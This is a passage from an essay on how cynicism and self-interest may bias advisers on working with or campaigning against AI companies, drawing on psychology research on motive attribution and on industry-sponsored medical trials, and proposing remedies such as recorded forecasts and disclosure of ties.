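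One commenter thought cooperation was more likely to produce a smooth transition to advanced AI, with fewer nasty surprises. He also cited the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each take an action alone, the group that most overestimates its benefits is the one that acts. If ten groups consider a harmful action, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The commenter said Conjecture's views on the difficulty of alignment put it in a minority, probably even among safety researchers, so it should not act alone in ways that most reasonable people considered dangerous. He urged people who shared its outlook to test their ideas about the threat empirically and to talk often with people who disagreed.

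The advice is good, but it applies at least as well to the companies. If ten companies must each decide whether a powerful system is safe to build, the most optimistic one will build it, and a mistake would be much harder to undo than a hostile advertisement. The appeal to the majority is also weaker than it looks. Many safety researchers work at frontier companies or depend on them for access, so the majority view may partly reflect who employs them.

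The commenter was fairly optimistic about using evaluations to guide governance, an approach that relied on companies acting when a test showed danger. By 2026 most of the leading companies had weakened or abandoned their promises to do so, so the pessimists made the better prediction on that question.

Empirical tests cannot settle everything that Conjecture was pessimistic about. A weaker model's good behaviour will not reassure someone who expects the deadliest problems to appear only in systems much more capable than today's. That position is coherent, but it implies that bad behaviour by weak models should not alarm them much either, unless they can explain why it is more informative than good behaviour.

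### Are people too cynical about one another?

Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how self-serving others are. Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, ran separate studies of married couples, video game enthusiasts, debaters and darts players. Participants divided responsibility for good and bad outcomes they had produced jointly with someone else, and estimated how others would divide it. They expected others to claim more of the credit than of the blame, and overestimated how much others did so. Cynicism was weaker among happily married couples and stronger when the other person had a stake in the judgement. A company's staff have a stake in judgements about the company, so we would expect outsiders to be too cynical about them.

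*Beliefs versus Reality* measures a similar error in more recent experiments, comparing how many people lied in various situations with how many others thought would lie. Across 31 comparisons with 8,126 participants, people overestimated dishonesty by an average of 13.6 percentage points. About 64 percent of them were too pessimistic by at least 5 points, while about 25 percent underestimated it. In a follow-up with 981 people, those who learnt the true figures came to expect others in general to be fairer and more trustworthy. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, adds that accurate figures tended to reduce support for heavy workplace surveillance.

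That last result shows the danger of applying this research too directly to AI companies. Most employees may well be more honest than critics assume, but a few executives under commercial pressure can still make a reckless decision, so an honest workforce doesn't remove the need for evaluators.

Political conflict may be a closer comparison. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the parties engaged in conflict. People who rated their own party thought it acted more from love of its own side (4.47 on average) than from hatred of the other (3.63). People who rated the opposing party thought it acted more from hatred (4.56) than from love (3.53). The gap was similar in a sample of 497 Israelis. A sample of 1,266 Palestinians attributed more hatred than love to Israelis,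 but rated the two motives almost equally for their own side, at 3.29 and 3.34.

In another study, of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was modest (−0.23), accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in willingness to negotiate, and it doesn't establish which came first.

Waytz and colleagues also tested a remedy with 331 Democrats and Republicans, offering some of them money for accurate answers about the opposing party. Participants who received no offer rated the other side's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those who received the offer rated love higher, at 4.70, compared with 4.35 for hatred. The offer also made people slightly more optimistic about reaching a resolution. Some participants may have guessed which answers would earn the money, but that would not explain the extra optimism as easily.

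Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people answer, not an error. They did not measure the parties' real motives, so nobody can tell from these studies whether the generous or the harsh answers were more accurate. An AI safety campaigner who thinks her own side wants to save lives and OpenAI wants money fits the pattern but could still be right.

Fear may strengthen the pattern. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* describes two later studies in which people who felt more threatened by another group took a worse view of its motives, but rated their own group's motives no differently. Someone who expects a company's product to kill everyone feels extremely threatened, so their belief about how hard alignment is might lower their opinion of the company's sincerity, although the two are separate questions. Causation could also run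 the other way, since a group with bad motives really is more threatening.

People can also judge a mixture of good and bad motives more harshly than pure selfishness. *The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), a replication with 501 Americans, confirmed that participants considered a person who acted from both altruistic and commercial motives less ethical than one who acted only from selfish ones. Anthropic says it exists for safety and also sells a chatbot, while few people expect altruism from xAI, so some critics may be angrier at Anthropic. Others have a sound strategic reason to focus on it, because a company that cares about its reputation is more likely to give in to pressure. An adviser can separate this reason from the anger by assessing which company is more dangerous before considering hypocrisy.

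### How optimism can mislead

Optimists are under at least as much temptation. An employee with shares gains when the company grows. After a few years she may also have a mortgage and a way of life that no non-profit salary would support, which makes it harder to conclude that she ought to leave. An evaluator or visiting researcher may own no shares but still need the company's permission to continue working. These interests can affect their advice without anyone lying, if they examine unwelcome arguments a little more strictly than welcome ones.

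Selective hiring can produce agreement without changing anybody's mind. Suppose half of all qualified researchers think a company does more good than harm, and the other half doubt it. If 60 percent of the first group would accept a job there, but only 10 percent of the doubters would, about 86 percent of the people who join will approve of the company. Their agreement would be just as strong if the company were doing great harm, though it might impress a visitor. The same arithmetic applies to a campaign group, where hardly anybody will think cooperation works.

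Loyalty then makes the agreement harder to question. One commenter on the advice never to work for these companies suspected that nearly everyone thinks they influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them. This can't be true of the average employee, because the influence people exert across a whole company must equal the influence they receive. A researcher who joins to change a company's culture should at least expect it to change her as well. Another commenter thought the advice was overstated and harmful, and objected that it pushed readers towards a conclusion instead of informing them.

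Confidential information can subtly cut insiders off from criticism. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled warning Henry Kissinger of this in 1968, when Kissinger was about to get access to highly secret intelligence. He told Kissinger that he would soon find it hard to learn from anybody without the same access, because he would always be wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew. An AI researcher who has seen unreleased models could dismiss an outsider in the same way. Sometimes she will be right, because the outsider doesn't know something that matters. But many criticisms of a company, such as the complaint that nobody can overrule its executives, don't depend on secret test results.

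The best evidence that money affects conclusions comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), combined 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the second ratio, if half of the independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second.

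The sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most standard measures of method, and better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, which a reader who checked only the methods would have missed. A system card could have a similar problem if every test is done competently but the company chose which tests to run and how to describe the results.

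Outside involvement may help reduce bias in industry research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 percent) favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 85 of 106 trials (about 80 percent) that combined industry and other funding. Bias could explain these results, but a manufacturer may also pay alone for the trials it most expects to succeed, and highly cited trials are more likely to have found something that worked.

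Optimists have also made some bad predictions. Early in 2023 an Anthropic employee published reasons for hope about AI, although he called a 95 percent chance of human extinction in his lifetime credible. He thought that if people at a leading company saw something that really scared them, the other companies would agree to a moratorium until somebody had investigated it thoroughly. The Hugging Face attack scared both Altman and Amodei, but their companies paused some of their own work for a few weeks and made a joint slowdown conditional on terms that nobody has yet agreed to.

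None of these psychologists or medical researchers studied people who give advice about AI companies. Their work makes both biases plausible but doesn't show how large either one is among AI strategists or which is larger, so anyone who says the other side is more biased is guessing.

Researchers could measure some of this distortion fairly easily. They could give advisers the same description of a company's conduct, such as a two-week pause after an accident, and change only the company's name. They could also use Kruger and Gilovich's method by asking campaigners and a company's staff to predict each other's answers to an anonymous survey, then comparing the predictions with the actual answers. If each group expected the other to be greedier or more dogmatic than it was, both would learn something useful about each other, whatever the truth about alignment.

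### What can advisers do about it?

An adviser can start by stating each belief separately. "Don't work at OpenAI" could mean that its leaders are insincere, that its methods will fail or that its safety staff have no power. If the adviser says which of these they believe, a reader can reject one and accept the rest. This would have shortened the argument about whether companies were pretending, in which the two sides took several exchanges to discover that they disagreed about deep learning. Stating beliefs separately also makes it easier to notice when an adviser has adjusted them to fit a conclusion they had already reached, though it doesn't prevent this.

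Conditional advice leaves more of the judgement to the reader. An adviser using the payoff model could name the values of p at which the best option changes, and let readers apply their own estimates. If the adviser's estimate is biased, a reader with a better one will still make the right choice. However, many people ask for advice because they have no estimate of their own, and they may adopt the adviser's.

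Recorded predictions make it harder to misremember what one expected. Suppose that in January a pessimist gave a 20 percent chance that OpenAI would shelve a finished model over safety that year, an optimist gave 70 percent, and OpenAI did shelve one. Under a common scoring rule that squares each person's error, the pessimist would score 0.64 and the optimist 0.09, where lower is better. One event is weak evidence of who is the better judge, but twenty might be enough to tell. Forecasters have to agree in advance on what counts, or they will argue about whether OpenAI really shelved the model for safety. Even then, a good record on small events may not predict accuracy about a catastrophe that can happen only once.

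Disclosing ties is simple and worth doing, for campaigners as much as for companies. A campaign group should say who funds it and whether its donors would leave if it praised a company, just as a researcher should disclose her shares in one. But disclosure doesn't remove the bias. Readers still have to guess how much to discount the advice, and could easily use the disclosure as an excuse to dismiss all of it.

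Reminding people that others will check their judgement may not help much. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports five preregistered studies of how self-interest affects judgements of someone's moral character. The researchers tried several ways of making participants feel accountable and found no consistent benefit. Teaching people about impartiality reduced the bias in one study but not in a later one. Paying for accuracy worked better in the experiment on Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that advisers would gain more from bets and forecasts with clear outcomes than from a general promise to be fair.

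People who take a job at a company despite their doubts can take practical steps to protect their judgement. The commenter who wrote about influence suggested living well below the new salary, keeping enough friends outside the company, and planning regular checks on whether their views are drifting. He also suggested publicly naming some events that would make them consider leaving and others that would make them leave. Such commitments are easy to reinterpret once the event happens, as the companies' own pledges were. They are probably more reliable if a friend outside the company agrees to judge whether a named event has happened.

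Both sides can also ask what evidence would change their minds. A pessimist might say she would think better of OpenAI if it let METR interview any employee and publish without permission. An optimist might say he would stop recommending Anthropic if it ended METR's access after a damaging report. A reader of the 2023 essay on hope tried a version of this by asking its writer for a second list, of truths the writer had left out because they were discouraging. The writer denied having filtered anything but supplied some less hopeful points.

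The question works less well on someone who thinks alignment is too hard for any current company to solve, because nothing a company is likely to do in the next year would change that view. It may still be possible to learn which of their beliefs are open to evidence. For example, they might be certain that Anthropic's methods will fail but quite unsure whether its leaders would stop if its own researchers told them the methods would fail.
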